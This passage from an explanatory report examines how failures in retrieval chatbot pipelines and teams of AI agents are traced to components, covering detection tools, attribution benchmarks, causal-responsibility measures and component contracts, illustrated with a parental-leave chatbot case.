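The labels matched in 218 cases (57.8%). Labelling every error "retriever" would have matched in 42.7%, so the rules help, but they are wrong too often to be relied on in any single case.

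RAGEC also attributed failures to the generator more often than people did, probably in part because that label can be assigned without all the evidence. People who look only at the final answer may also blame the model too readily. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works on AI systems that write software, along with other sources, and concluded that many failures that seem to come from the model start elsewhere in the system.

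The human labels may contain errors too. Leung and colleagues did the labelling themselves and did not report how often they agreed on the same case. Repeating the automatic judgment does not show that it is correct. When RAGEC classified each error ten times, it gave the same type every time for 388 of the 832 errors, but its most frequent choice matched the human label in only about 40% of the cases that people had checked.

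### Why shares of errors mislead

After Leung and colleagues repaired their pipeline, RAGEC's labels changed as follows.

| Component | Errors before | Share before | Errors after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunker | 239 | 28.7% | 88 | 16.5% |
| Retriever | 262 | 31.5% | 130 | 24.3% |
| Ranker | 59 | 7.1% | 28 | 5.2% |
| Generator | 272 | 32.7% | 288 | 53.9% |
| Total | 832 | 100% | 534 | 100% |

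A manager who saw only the shares might think that the model had become much worse. In fact, the generator's errors rose by just 16. Its share jumped because errors in the other components fell from 560 to 246. If the generator's count had stayed at exactly 272, its share would still have risen to

272 / (272 + 246) = 52.5%

Errors per thousand questions are a fairer measure than each component's share of the errors. The generator's rate rose from 88 to 93, while the chunker's fell from 77 to 28. A supplier whose contract limited its share of the errors could exceed that limit only because the deployer had improved its own chunker.

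The counts are not fully independent. The repaired pipeline passes more chunks to the model, so more wrong answers meet RAGEC's condition for a generator error. The software might previously have attributed some of the 288 generator errors to the retriever or ranker. The mix of generator errors also changed, with fabricated answers rising from 34 to 53 and misinterpretations falling from 178 to 164.

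### Finding faults without a correct answer

RAGLog, a detector built by Naveed and colleagues, does not need prepared correct answers, which don't exist for the questions that employees ask a live chatbot. It records the calls that a pipeline makes to outside services and sorts them into five stages: question rewriter, embedder, retriever, ranker and generator. Fixed rules correctly sorted all 80,778 calls from the five pipelines in the study, and a language model handles calls that the rules do not recognise.

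RAGLog then takes many measurements of each run. Simple rules test, for example, whether a year in the original question is still in the rewritten one. An embedding model measures how similar the question is to the retrieved chunks. Five more checks use a small language model, by default Claude Haiku 5.5.

#### The evidence-flow check

One of these five, the evidence-flow check, traces the information needed to answer the question through the pipeline. The language model lists each piece of that information, then judges whether it appears in the chunks passed to the generator and whether it appears in chunks that the ranker left out. The model also judges whether the answer includes the piece, omits it, changes it or describes it as unknown.

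| Where the necessary information is | Likely location of the fault |
|---|---|
| In none of the retrieved chunks | Retriever |
| Only in chunks that the ranker left out | Ranker |
| In the chunks passed on, but missing or wrong in the answer | Generator |

In the leave case, the result depends on whether the language model recognises that part-time staff may have a separate rule. The retriever placed the exception ninth, so a model that reads all ten chunks might find it and identify the ranker as the faulty component. If the retriever had returned only eight chunks, the log would contain no sign of an exception, and "16 weeks" would look like a complete answer.

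#### The stage classifiers

No single check decides the result. RAGLog has a separate classifier for each stage, which uses measurements from the whole run to estimate the probability that the stage is faulty. Each classifier is a weighted average of three statistical models, which Naveed and colleagues trained on 1,000 labelled runs:

P(fault) = ⅓ × logistic regression + ½ × boosted trees + ⅙ × randomised trees

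Logistic regression multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results. Boosted trees can learn combinations, such as a low similarity score that matters only when the answer also lacks a necessary fact. Randomised trees make the estimate steadier. If the three models estimate the probability of a ranker fault as 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.7.

RAGLog flags the stage if this probability reaches a threshold. Naveed and colleagues set each threshold using the training runs, allowing false alarms for at most 10% of fault-free stages. Finally, RAGLog withdraws a flag on the retriever if the missing information appears only in chunks that the ranker left out.

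#### Accuracy, false alarms and cost

Naveed and colleagues compared RAGLog with two general-purpose coding agents, which received the same logs and the same definitions of a fault. Precision is the share of flagged stages that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty stages that a tool flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The first three results pool all stages in 1,500 runs without injected faults.

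| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 | Fault-free runs flagged | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGLog | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 13.6% | $0.005 |
| Claude Code | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 5.4% | $0.011 |
| Codex | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 4.0% | $0.037 |

Claude Code ran on the same language model as RAGLog, so the difference in their results comes from the tools' design. The agents flagged few stages and were usually right about those, but missed more than half of the faults. They did worst on runs that had a fault but still ended in a correct answer. RAGLog identified a faulty stage in 144 of those 202 runs, Claude Code in 59 and Codex in 32. The agents may have relied on visibly bad answers to decide where to look.

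The gap nearly closed on runs with injected faults, where the F1 scores were 0.84 for RAGLog, 0.80 for Claude Code and 0.82 for Codex. Injected faults, such as an added year or a question cut in half, may be easier to notice in a log than ordinary errors. RAGLog's average F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.67 when Naveed and colleagues tested it on a pipeline they had left out of the training data.

False alarms matter more in a reliable pipeline. In the test, 37% of runs contained a fault, and RAGLog flagged 84% of those. Suppose only 5% of a company's runs are faulty and the detection rates stay the same. Out of 1,000 runs, RAGLog would flag 42 of the 50 faulty ones and 129 of the 950 others, so about three in four alarms would be false. The analysis would cost about $5, far less than paying staff to inspect the 171 flagged runs. The company could raise the thresholds, but RAGLog would then miss more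 faults.

RAGLog has no stage for the post-processor or for the chunker, which finishes before the question arrives. A chunker fault can therefore appear only as a fault in another stage, usually the retriever or ranker. If a formatter deleted the sentence "At 15 hours a week, you get 8" during post-processing, RAGLog could correctly find no fault in any of its stages even though the employee read the wrong answer.

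The F1 scores measure agreement with the language models that labelled the test runs. The two main judges agreed on 94% of stage decisions, but they could have made the same mistakes.

### Testing whether harmless changes matter

Testers can also check a pipeline without correct answers by comparing two runs. A metamorphic relation is a statement of how a program's outputs should be related when its input changes in a known way. For example, changing "I work 15 hours a week" to "I work fifteen hours a week" should not change the chunks, their ranking or the answer. A tester can check this without knowing how much leave the employee gets.

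Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, use such relations to score each component of a system. For every test, they run the system on an original input and a changed one. A component deviates if it breaks any of its relations, and the test fails if at least one component deviates. The score for component *i* is

failure contribution of *i* = failing tests in which *i* deviates / all failing tests

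Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores then gives every component a share:

share of *i* = failure contribution of *i* / sum of all failure contributions

Suppose 100 tests of the leave chatbot fail. The retriever deviates in 60 of them, the ranker in 80 and the model in 60. The scores are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6, so the shares are 30%, 40% and 30%.

This test can fail even when the model answers correctly, because the retriever might return different chunks after the wording changes. It can also pass when the answer is wrong, for example if the chatbot incorrectly tells the employee "16 weeks" under both wordings and every component behaves consistently.

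Chowdhury and D'Souza tried the method on a vision system for a railway maintenance vehicle. An object detector finds signs and signals in a picture and sends some of them to one of five classifiers, for example to read a speed limit. The researchers added simulated fog, snow, blur and other disturbances to railway pictures. One relation required the detector to find no new objects in the altered picture, and another required it to keep the same labels for the objects it still found.

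In fog, the detector scored 0.45, the speed-sign classifier 0.30 and the main-signal classifier 0.10. The other three classifiers never ran. The paper presents these scores as shares, but they add up to 0.85 for fog and 1.05 for brightness changes, so the order of the components is more informative than the exact values.

The scores measure association, not causation. Fog affects both the picture the detector receives and the part of it a classifier receives, so the detector and classifier can both deviate without either affecting the other. A component can also deviate only because an earlier one did. In the invented example, the ranker's 80 deviations might include all 60 cases in which the retriever had already returned different chunks. If stabilizing the retriever would prevent those 60, only 20 deviations would originate in the ranker, even though it has the highest score.

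Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that the method is correlational. They argue that better relations would bring it closer to identifying causes, but these alone would not separate the ranker's own 20 deviations from the 60 it inherited. Once the scores have singled out these components, an engineer could separate the two groups with a replacement test, giving the ranker the retriever's original chunks during the changed run and checking whether it still deviates.

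### Attribution in teams of AI agents

Much of the recent work on reading logs concerns teams of AI agents that divide a task and exchange messages. These teams have no fixed order of steps, and the same agent may act many times, so researchers want methods that identify both the responsible agent and the step where the decisive error occurred. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that agent-level accuracy is the coarser measure, because a method can pick the right agent but the wrong action.

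*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark for using logs to identify which agent caused a failure and at which step. The paper tested three ways of using a language model: giving it the whole log at once, having it go through the log step by step until it finds a mistake, and having it repeatedly choose the half of the log that contains the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent but only 14.2% for the step.

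Later methods do much better. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a method that examines how agents use the information they receive. It first estimates which earlier steps each step relied on. It then checks the most likely of these handoffs to see whether the receiving agent used its source correctly, repeated an existing error, repaired one or introduced a new one. Finally, a model reads the whole log together with these findings and chooses a step, which may be one the checks didn't flag.

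In one failed run, a team of agents had to find which birthplaces of US presidents were farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent read the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and that mistake carried through to the final answer. Knowing that this agent relied on the program would not reveal the error. In BLADE's tests, information about which steps relied on which gave mixed results alone. Adding the checks of how agents used the results they relied on raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four sets where the researchers compared the two.

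| Test set | Origin of the errors | BLADE, agent | BLADE, step | Whole log at once, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-crafted teams | Natural | 58.6% | 31.0% | 24.1% |
| Who&When, generated teams | Natural | 66.7% | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | Injected | 84.0% | 80.9% | 78.7% |
| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | Injected | 59.2% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | Injected | 65.4% | 65.4% | 54.3% |

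Guo, Long and Zhang ran eight methods with the same decision model, and BLADE had the best or joint-best step accuracy on every set. Analysing all 1,228 failed runs cost about $1.90. But the simple method of reading the whole log also did far better than the 2025 figure of 14.2%, so much of the progress since then probably comes from better models.

Injected errors seem to be much easier to find than natural ones. BLADE found the decisive step in 31.0% of the natural failures in the hand-crafted teams and 80.9% of the injected failures in the Magentic-One set. Both sets are based on the same agent system, but their tasks differ, so the comparison is not exact. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro was built by inserting a controlled error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed. This is good evidence that the inserted error caused the failure, but a natural failure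 may involve several errors, none of which stands out.

The records can also give away the answer. In 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs, a log that tracked the team's progress revealed the inserted step. Guo, Long and Zhang removed that log before testing because a method could otherwise score well by comparing two of its fields.

The hand-crafted set may be the most relevant to a company investigating a real failure. Even the best method identified the wrong step more than two thirds of the time on that set. This makes it far too unreliable for deciding who should pay, though it can still help investigators choose where to look first.

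### Blaming the earliest error

Benchmarks for agent teams usually treat the earliest decisive error as the right answer, meaning the first error whose correction would have prevented the failure. Leung and colleagues instead told their annotators to choose the earliest faulty stage, where the mistake may have done no harm.

*Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step precisely. For a failed run, let

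*K* = {*t* : correcting step *t* alone, then rerunning everything after it, turns failure into success}

The decisive step is the smallest *t* in *K*. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) also requires that no later step repaired the error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that *K* may contain several steps and takes the earliest, following the benchmark's labelling rules. This keeps labels consistent but does not show that the earliest step contributed more than the others.

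Looking for the first mistake of any kind works poorly. In the 202 faulty runs that still ended in a correct answer, for example, the first fault did no visible harm. Leung and colleagues tried a version of RAGEC that started at the chunker and stopped at the first error. Its choices matched people's in 47.5% of cases, compared with 57.8% for the backward version, even though the people had chosen the earliest faulty stage. The forward version correctly identified no chunker errors, because it evaluated the chunks without information about how later components used them.

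The results for agent teams are less clear. Reading the log step by step gave an average step accuracy of 48.5%, against 52.0% for reading the whole log at once, but the step-by-step method was slightly better on the hand-crafted teams. These comparisons of search methods cannot test whether the earliest decisive error deserves the blame, because the benchmarks assume that it does.

Some newer methods are designed to avoid blaming a harmless early step. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) has a model check, for each candidate error, whether a later step fixed it and whether an unbroken chain of causes links it to the failure. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) notes in its instructions that early exploratory steps are often normal, though it still favors the earliest of several similar candidates. The same caution makes sense for a pipeline that searches more than once, since a broad first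 search may be a reasonable start.

A more basic problem is that the earliest error depends on where the record starts. RAGLog's record of the leave case starts with the employee's question, so the earliest fault it could show is probably the ranker's. If the record included chunking, the failure could be traced to the missing heading. If it included the writing of the handbook, the failure could be traced to the author, because more explicit wording might have prevented it. The author made no mistake, but writing that sentence could still be a step in *K*.

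The earliest fault is a useful place for engineers to start repairs. In runs with a fault and a wrong answer, the earliest stage that RAGLog flagged was the earliest faulty one 78% of the time, compared with 59% for Claude Code and 55% for Codex. Who is responsible is a separate question. *LongRCA Bench* similarly scores the responsible role and the decisive step independently, and the responsible role can be one that did not produce the step.

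## Dividing responsibility when several components contributed

Deciding what caused a harm usually starts with the but-for test, under which a person's or component's behaviour is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Courts use this test, and engineers apply it when they replace one component's output with a correct one and rerun the pipeline. It works well when a failure has one cause. It also works when a failure needed two faults, because repairing either one prevents the failure, so the test identifies both.

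The test fails when either of two faults alone would have caused the outcome. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes a forest that burns after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, where either would have started the fire. The forest would still have burned if only one of them had been absent, so neither counts as a cause under the test. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined.

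If an answer becomes correct only after two repairs, either fault alone was enough to keep it wrong, so the failure was overdetermined. *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* found such failures fairly often, but they may be rarer in physical accidents. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a proposal for auditing harm caused by groups of AI agents and robots, collected 42 public records of robot accidents and found none that were overdetermined. Whenever several things had gone wrong, all of them had been necessary for the accident to happen.

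### Three measures for the parental-leave answer

Suppose engineers consider three repairs for the leave chatbot, which answered "16 weeks" instead of "8 weeks":

- the chunker adds the heading "Parental leave" to the chunk with the exception;
- the ranker passes on that chunk, still without a heading;
- the system prompt tells the model to look for a rule about the employee's hours, and to warn the employee if it finds none.

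To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each combination of repairs either always works or never does, and that only "8 weeks" counts as correct. Repairing only the chunker, so that the chunk includes the heading, works because the ranker then ranks the chunk as relevant and the model can interpret it. Repairing only the ranker fails because the model doesn't use a sentence that doesn't mention parental leave. Repairing only the system prompt fails because the exception never reaches the model. Repairing both the ranker and the system prompt works.

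The but-for test identifies only the chunker. That seems incomplete, since the ranker and the prompt could have prevented the failure between them.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by counting how far each cause was from being decisive:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + *k*)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause alone. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. In an 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before one vote decided the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning vote is decisive and has a degree of 1.

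For the chunker, *k* is 0 and the degree of responsibility is 1. Repairing the prompt alone would leave the answer wrong, but then repairing the ranker would correct it, so the ranker's *k* is 1 and its degree is 1/2. The same reasoning gives the prompt a degree of 1/2.

The Shapley value divides responsibility by considering every order in which the components could be repaired. A component's share is the fraction of those orders in which its repair is the one that corrects the answer. Investigators also use the Shapley value to score retrieved passages.

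| Order of repairs | Repair that corrects the answer |
|---|---|
| Chunker, ranker, prompt | Chunker |
| Chunker, prompt, ranker | Chunker |
| Ranker, chunker, prompt | Chunker |
| Prompt, chunker, ranker | Chunker |
| Ranker, prompt, chunker | Prompt |
| Prompt, ranker, chunker | Ranker |

The chunker's share is 4/6, or 2/3, and the ranker and prompt have 1/6 each.

An engineer who can make only one repair needs the but-for result. The degree of responsibility is better for finding weak points. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to measure fault tolerance, since a component with a degree of 1 for a good result has no backup. Only the Shapley value divides a fixed total. If the wrong answer cost the employer £1,200, the Shapley shares would be £800, £200 and £200. Someone who mistook the degrees for shares would charge £1,200, £600 and £600, twice the actual cost.

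Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, combine the but-for test with the Shapley value. They first find the smallest groups of participants that could have prevented an outcome by acting differently while everyone else behaved as before. They then use the Shapley value to divide responsibility among individuals, choosing it because it is familiar and standard while acknowledging that other measures exist. When applied to a pipeline, the Shapley value gives equal weight to every order in which the components could be repaired. This weighting is a convention for dividing a total, and no evidence about the pipeline could show that it is the right one.

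### How the choice of repairs changes the result

All these figures depend on which repairs the investigator considers. Suppose a fourth repair makes the post-processor send an answer back to the model if one of the five chunks mentions weekly hours and the answer does not. This repair works only if the ranker has passed on the exception.

| Version of the case | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
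|---|---|---|
| Original three repairs | Chunker 1, ranker 1/2, prompt 1/2 | Chunker 2/3, ranker 1/6, prompt 1/6 |
| Nobody can change the chunker | Ranker 1/2, prompt 1/2 | Ranker 1/2, prompt 1/2 |
| A warning counts as a correct answer | Chunker 1, prompt 1, ranker 0 | Chunker 1/2, prompt 1/2, ranker 0 |
| The post-processor's repair is also possible | Chunker 1, ranker 1/2, prompt 1/2, post-processor 1/2 | Chunker 7/12, ranker 1/4, prompt 1/12, post-processor 1/12 |

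In the last version, repairing the chunker corrects the answer in 14 of the 24 possible repair orders, repairing the ranker in 6, and repairing the prompt or the post-processor in 2 each. The chunker's share falls from 2/3 to 7/12 only because someone identified another possible repair. The ranker now has a larger share than the prompt because repairing it together with either the prompt or the post-processor corrects the answer. The ranker's degree of responsibility stays at 1/2, since that measure depends only on the smallest set of repairs that needs the ranker to correct the answer.

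Investigators also have to decide whether to divide responsibility among components or among companies before calculating shares, because the choice can change the result. Suppose a vendor supplied the chunker and the employer controls both the ranker and the prompt. Either company could have prevented the failure alone, so the but-for test identifies both, and each has a Shapley share of 1/2. The employer's two components had a combined share of 1/3 when they were treated separately.

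#### A fault that never had an effect

Suppose the pipeline also has a formatter that keeps only the first sentence of each answer, and that a correct answer would have given the exception in its second sentence. The model wrote only "16 weeks", so the formatter had no exception to delete. Repairing the chunker alone would no longer help, because the formatter would then delete the exception. No single component would therefore count as the cause under the but-for test.

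Halpern discusses a similar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's hits first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. Halpern's definition holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, which makes Suzy's throw the only cause. Similarly, if we hold fixed the fact that the formatter deleted nothing, the chunker is a cause and the formatter is not. An investigator can do this only if the log shows the answer before and after formatting.

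Baier and colleagues disagree and hold Suzy and Billy equally responsible. They compare the pair to two assassins who shoot the same person without knowing about each other, and argue that the law would hold both responsible whichever bullet arrived first. The comparison is less convincing for a formatter, which has no intentions. It makes sense to leave the formatter out when dealing with the employee's complaint. Engineers should still repair it, because the next answer with an exception may reach the formatter intact.

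#### Normal behaviour

People also tend to look for causes among unusual events. A fire needs oxygen, but few investigators would list oxygen as a cause. Halpern builds this into the definition by ranking possible situations from more to less normal and considering only alternatives at least as normal as what happened. The ranking can reflect what usually happens, moral rules, agreed conventions, the law or the terms of a contract. For example, if a seat belt breaks in a fatal crash and did not meet the legal standard, the belt could count as a cause of the death. If it met the standard and broke under extreme force, the blame would go to the circumstances of the crash.

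The normality ranking can determine the whole result. If short chunks without headings are standard practice, a chunker that adds headings is less normal than the one in the leave case, so the chunker no longer counts as a cause. The ranker's limit of five is also a common setting, and many prompts don't cover part-time staff. An investigator using common practice as the standard could therefore conclude that nothing caused the failure. But if the vendor had promised chunks that made sense on their own, the investigator would have to treat the missing heading as a departure from the norm. Halpern warns that a modeller can make any causal claim false by choosing a suitable ranking, so anyone who presents such a result should also have to defend the ranking.

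### Causal share and duty

Someone can cause harm without doing anything wrong. Du and Chen demonstrated this in 600 simulated incidents in which malicious participants made the harm depend on what an innocent participant did. In one version, the attacker gave a dangerous command only after receiving an ordinary message from the innocent participant. The innocent participant's degree of responsibility was 1 in every incident, although it had followed all its rules.

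Foresight matters as well. Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame as the average degree of responsibility over the situations that a person considered possible before acting:

degree of blame = Σ P(situation) × degree of responsibility in that situation

Chockler and Halpern give the example of a firing squad of ten in which one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The person with that rifle has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a blame of 1/10. Suppose the engineer who set the ranker's limit thought there was a 10% chance of a case like the leave answer, where the ranker's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The engineer's blame would be 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05. A lawyer could argue that the engineer should have expected more such cases, and Chockler and Halpern allow the calculation to use what someone ought to have known. They leave out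 a person's intentions and alternatives, which both matter to moral judgment.

#### The argument from assigned tasks

In another of Halpern's examples, a patient stays ill because his doctor forgets to treat him. Any of the hospital's 99 other doctors could have given him the medicine, but it seems absurd to call them all causes. The normality ranking excludes them because doctors do not normally treat patients assigned to someone else.

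By the same reasoning, the post-processor is not responsible for missing the exception, because its task was only to compare the answer with the five chunks, and it did so correctly. If everything that could have caught the error were responsible, the list would have no natural end, since it would include a second language model, a clerk and any other suitable check on the market. Blaming a check for errors outside its task would also penalise the supplier for offering it.

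Jarmak adds that responsibility should match control, although there is little evidence for this as an engineering practice. A responsible person needs the authority to stop an action, access to the relevant information, suitable tools and enough time. If any of these is missing, the organisation should supply it or move the responsibility to someone who has all four. For example, the post-processor could block the answer but had no access to the exception.

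#### The cheapest-preventer argument

The opposing view places the duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, whatever anyone agreed beforehand. Legal scholars call this party the cheapest cost avoider. If that party has to pay for the harm, it has a reason to take the precaution, and the combined cost of harm and prevention falls. This view also stops a team from escaping blame by never accepting a task in writing, which the argument from assigned tasks would allow.

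On this view, the post-processor's owner seems much more at fault. The weekly-hours rule would have held back the answer, and the post-processor could have applied it without access to the exception, because the rule requires only the question and the cited passage.

Which component's owner could have prevented the failure with the least work depends on how many failures the comparison includes. Suppose the hours rule takes four hours to write, adding headings to every chunk takes eight, and the personnel department could change "8 weeks" to "8 weeks of parental leave" in the handbook in ten minutes. For this one answer, the personnel department had the least work to do, although the handbook was correct. If the handbook has 60 sentences that depend on a distant heading, rewriting them all takes ten hours, so changing the chunker is faster. The hours rule takes less time than either, but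 it covers only questions that mention hours and would hold back some correct answers.

The two arguments are compatible when one concerns blame for the past and the other concerns duties for the future. The employer can accept that the post-processor was not at fault and still add the hours rule the next day. The arguments conflict when the owner of a check already knew about the gap. If a supplier had seen its citation check approve incomplete answers for other customers, a short warning would have taken less work than any repair, and the lack of a written task would be a poor excuse. If the owner did not know, it seems fairer to blame the employer, which was in the best position to compare the repairs and assign the task.

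Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, gives a different reason for placing responsibility late in the chain. Under the paper's Downstream Principle, whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it, so an AI agent has to reject false results from a tool. The agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent. In the leave case, this would make the employer answerable for approving "16 weeks", which is plausible. But the principle works poorly for the post-processor, because nothing in its five chunks contradicted the answer. Burgess also gives end users the final responsibility for using a service, which would make the employee partly responsible for trusting the chatbot. The tribunal in the Air Canada case took the opposite view of a customer who relied on a chatbot.

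### Audita

Du and Chen built Audita to report causes and duties separately. It works in four steps:

1. Each participant signs its messages, cites the earlier messages it acted on and states the effect it intends. The system seals these records so that later changes are detectable.
2. After a failure, Audita discards every message whose intended effect never contributed to the harm. This step would clear the formatter that deleted nothing.
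3. It looks for the smallest sets of messages or omissions that would have prevented the harm if they had been different, and confirms each set by rerunning the system.
4. For each participant, it reports the duties that applied, any breach, the degree of responsibility and the harm.

The degree for a set is

degree = 1 / (number of items changed + number of items held fixed)

Each participant's degree of responsibility is the highest degree of any set that includes one of its messages or omissions. For the three repairs in the leave case, one minimal set contains only the chunker and the other contains the ranker and the prompt, so the chunker's degree is again 1 and the ranker and the prompt each have 1/2.

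In practice, Audita compares a message only with its absence, not with a better version of it. The leave answer could not have reached the employee without the outputs of the chunker, ranker, model and post-processor, so each of these components would probably get a degree of 1. Audita marks participants that faithfully pass on someone else's error as "conduits" and uses breaches of duty to distinguish the rest. It builds in the argument from assigned tasks, because an omission counts only if someone registered a duty beforehand. The post-processor's missing hours rule would therefore not appear in the analysis unless the employer had assigned that task.

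When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. They also tested teams of language models on arithmetic problems, with several solvers and an aggregator that combined their answers. In 138 of 145 failures, both a solver and the aggregator were responsible. But this result depends on the aggregator's declared duty to combine the answers in a particular way. Without that duty, only one component would have been responsible for many of these failures.

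Without access to the correct answers, Audita had an average error of 0.159 on these failures, compared with 0.223 for Shapley values and 0.589 for a language model acting as a judge. The comparison favours Audita because the reference scores were themselves degrees of responsibility adjusted for duty. Shapley shares must add up to 1 and those degrees need not, so the two can differ even when both are calculated correctly. In the leave case, the degrees are 1, 1/2 and 1/2 and the Shapley shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, a total difference of 1. The results on 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault are more telling. Audita never named a culprit, while the language-model judges named one every time, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "none".

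Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions. The first is that investigators can rerun the system exactly. This is rarely possible with a model on a supplier's servers, so they would have to make a statistical estimate from repeated runs. The second is that participants influence each other only through recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, Audita missed some of the responsibility but did not overstate anyone's. The third is that nobody steals the keys that participants use to sign messages. The evidence comes from simulated robots and arithmetic problems, so it does not show how well the method would work on a retrieval pipeline.

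### The responsibility tensor

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose dividing responsibility into shares. They first define a party's causal contribution as

contribution = P(harm | what happened) − P(harm | what happened without the party's relevant decisions)

A party's share of responsibility is proportional to its contribution if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and is zero otherwise. The standard is what a reasonably informed person in that role should have anticipated, so a company cannot avoid responsibility by keeping poor records. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have closed the gap through standards, monitoring or compensation, so that all the shares add up to 1.

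The contribution formula is the but-for test with probabilities, so it has the same weakness. If different companies supplied the ranker and the system prompt, removing either company's decision alone would not correct the answer about leave. Both companies would have a contribution of zero, however foreseeable the failure was. If nobody could change the chunker, the formula would assign all responsibility to institutions.

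The equations also do not determine the size of the remainder. If only the employer contributed to a failure and could have foreseen it, the conditions are satisfied by an employer's share of 0.9 and a remainder of 0.1, but also by 0.5 for each.

To record different kinds of responsibility, Hu and colleagues use a responsibility tensor, a three-dimensional table with an entry for each party, harm and dimension, such as law, professional standards or engineering practice. A party's overall share of a harm is

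share = Σ weight of dimension × party's entry for that dimension

Suppose the vendor's entries are 0.6 for standards and 0.2 for practice, and the employer's are 0.2 and 0.6. With equal weights, each party's share is 0.4. If standards have a weight of 0.75 and practice 0.25, the vendor's share rises to 0.5 and the employer's falls to 0.3.

Hu and colleagues call the causal contribution a "theoretical anchor" that investigators can only approximate from logs, reruns and controlled tests. Their experiments show that software can often recognise a failing run from its early steps, which helps to stop the run but does not measure anyone's contribution. They also apply the tensor to an AI agent that navigates websites, but put no numbers in it. They link a badly aimed search query to the developer of the agent's search skill, and a detour to an outside search engine to the platform's operator.

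They expect people with different values to disagree about the weights, and argue that writing the weights down at least makes the disagreement visible. They want the parties to set the weights before deployment. For the leave chatbot, the employer and the chunker's vendor would have to agree on the weights before either knew which ones would reduce its own share of the responsibility.

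## Dividing tests and ownership among teams

Many disputes over how to share responsibility arise because nobody decided beforehand what each component had to do. Before release, an employer can write down each component's job, test whether the component does it and name someone responsible for it. The employer also needs to divide up the tests, because no single kind can both find every failure and identify its source.

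Chowdhury and D'Souza describe the limits of the two usual kinds of test. A whole-pipeline test treats the system as a closed box, so it can detect a failure but not identify which component caused it. Testing a component in isolation cannot detect faults that arise only when components interact.

The leave chatbot shows both problems. A whole-pipeline test with the 15-hour employee's question would have produced "16 weeks" and revealed a failure, but it would not have shown whether to change the chunker, the ranker or the system prompt. Separate component tests might all have passed, because each component could meet its own specification.

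### Five kinds of test

Component tests check one component against its contract, the written list of its assumptions and guarantees. They are quick, and a failed test shows which component to repair. For example, each time someone changed the chunker, a program could check in seconds that every chunk has a heading.

Pair tests run two components together. A test of the chunker and ranker would give the ranker real chunks instead of tidy handmade examples, and check that the exception for part-time staff ranks high enough. Six components in a row have five adjacent pairs, but components can also depend on others further away. For example, a privacy filter that removes the employee's hours needs to be tested with the post-processor's hours rule.

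Whole-pipeline tests check only the answer the user would see. Teams should try the test set on a system that ought to fail. Jarmak ran a benchmark on a dummy agent that only repeated its instructions, and some of the automatic checks gave it credit. One check gave it full marks because the words the check searched for were already in the instructions. The employer could do the same with a dummy chatbot that always answers "16 weeks." If the chatbot scored well, the test set would have too few questions from part-time staff.

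Fault injection tests whether later components catch or tolerate an earlier fault. It should also cover whatever a check needs to run. In one of Jarmak's projects, a control was supposed to block code changes until someone had reproduced the bug, but it blocked nothing when a required program was missing. A tester could cut off the post-processor's access to the handbook and confirm that the post-processor withholds answers instead of approving them.

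Monitoring continues after release because documents, users' questions and suppliers' models all change. Live questions have no prepared answers, so monitoring relies on complaints, log analysis and checks of metamorphic relations, such as whether the chatbot gives the same answer when a question says "fifteen hours" instead of "15 hours". The employer can also ask the live chatbot a fixed set of questions with known answers every night.

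### Contracts for the chunker and post-processor

Naveed and colleagues list the inputs and outputs of each pipeline stage, which is a good start for a contract. A contract also has to specify what must be true of those inputs and outputs, and what the component does when its input is unsuitable. For the leave chatbot, two of the contracts might look like this.

| | Chunker | Post-processor |
|---|---|---|
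| May assume | The personnel department supplies only the current handbook, with its headings marked | It receives the employee's original question, the draft answer and the cited chunks, and can open the full handbook section behind each chunk |
| Must guarantee | Every sentence appears whole in at least one chunk. Every chunk starts with its section heading and records the handbook version | Every number in the answer appears in a cited chunk. If the question mentions weekly hours, the post-processor searches the whole section for a rule about hours and blocks an answer that ignores it. The displayed answer keeps every condition in the draft |
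| If an assumption fails | Rejects the document and notifies the personnel department | Withholds the answer and refers the employee to the personnel department |
| Does not promise | That one chunk contains every exception to a rule | That the handbook is correct |

Either contract would probably have prevented the failure, because the chunker would have kept the heading with the exception or the post-processor would have searched the whole section.

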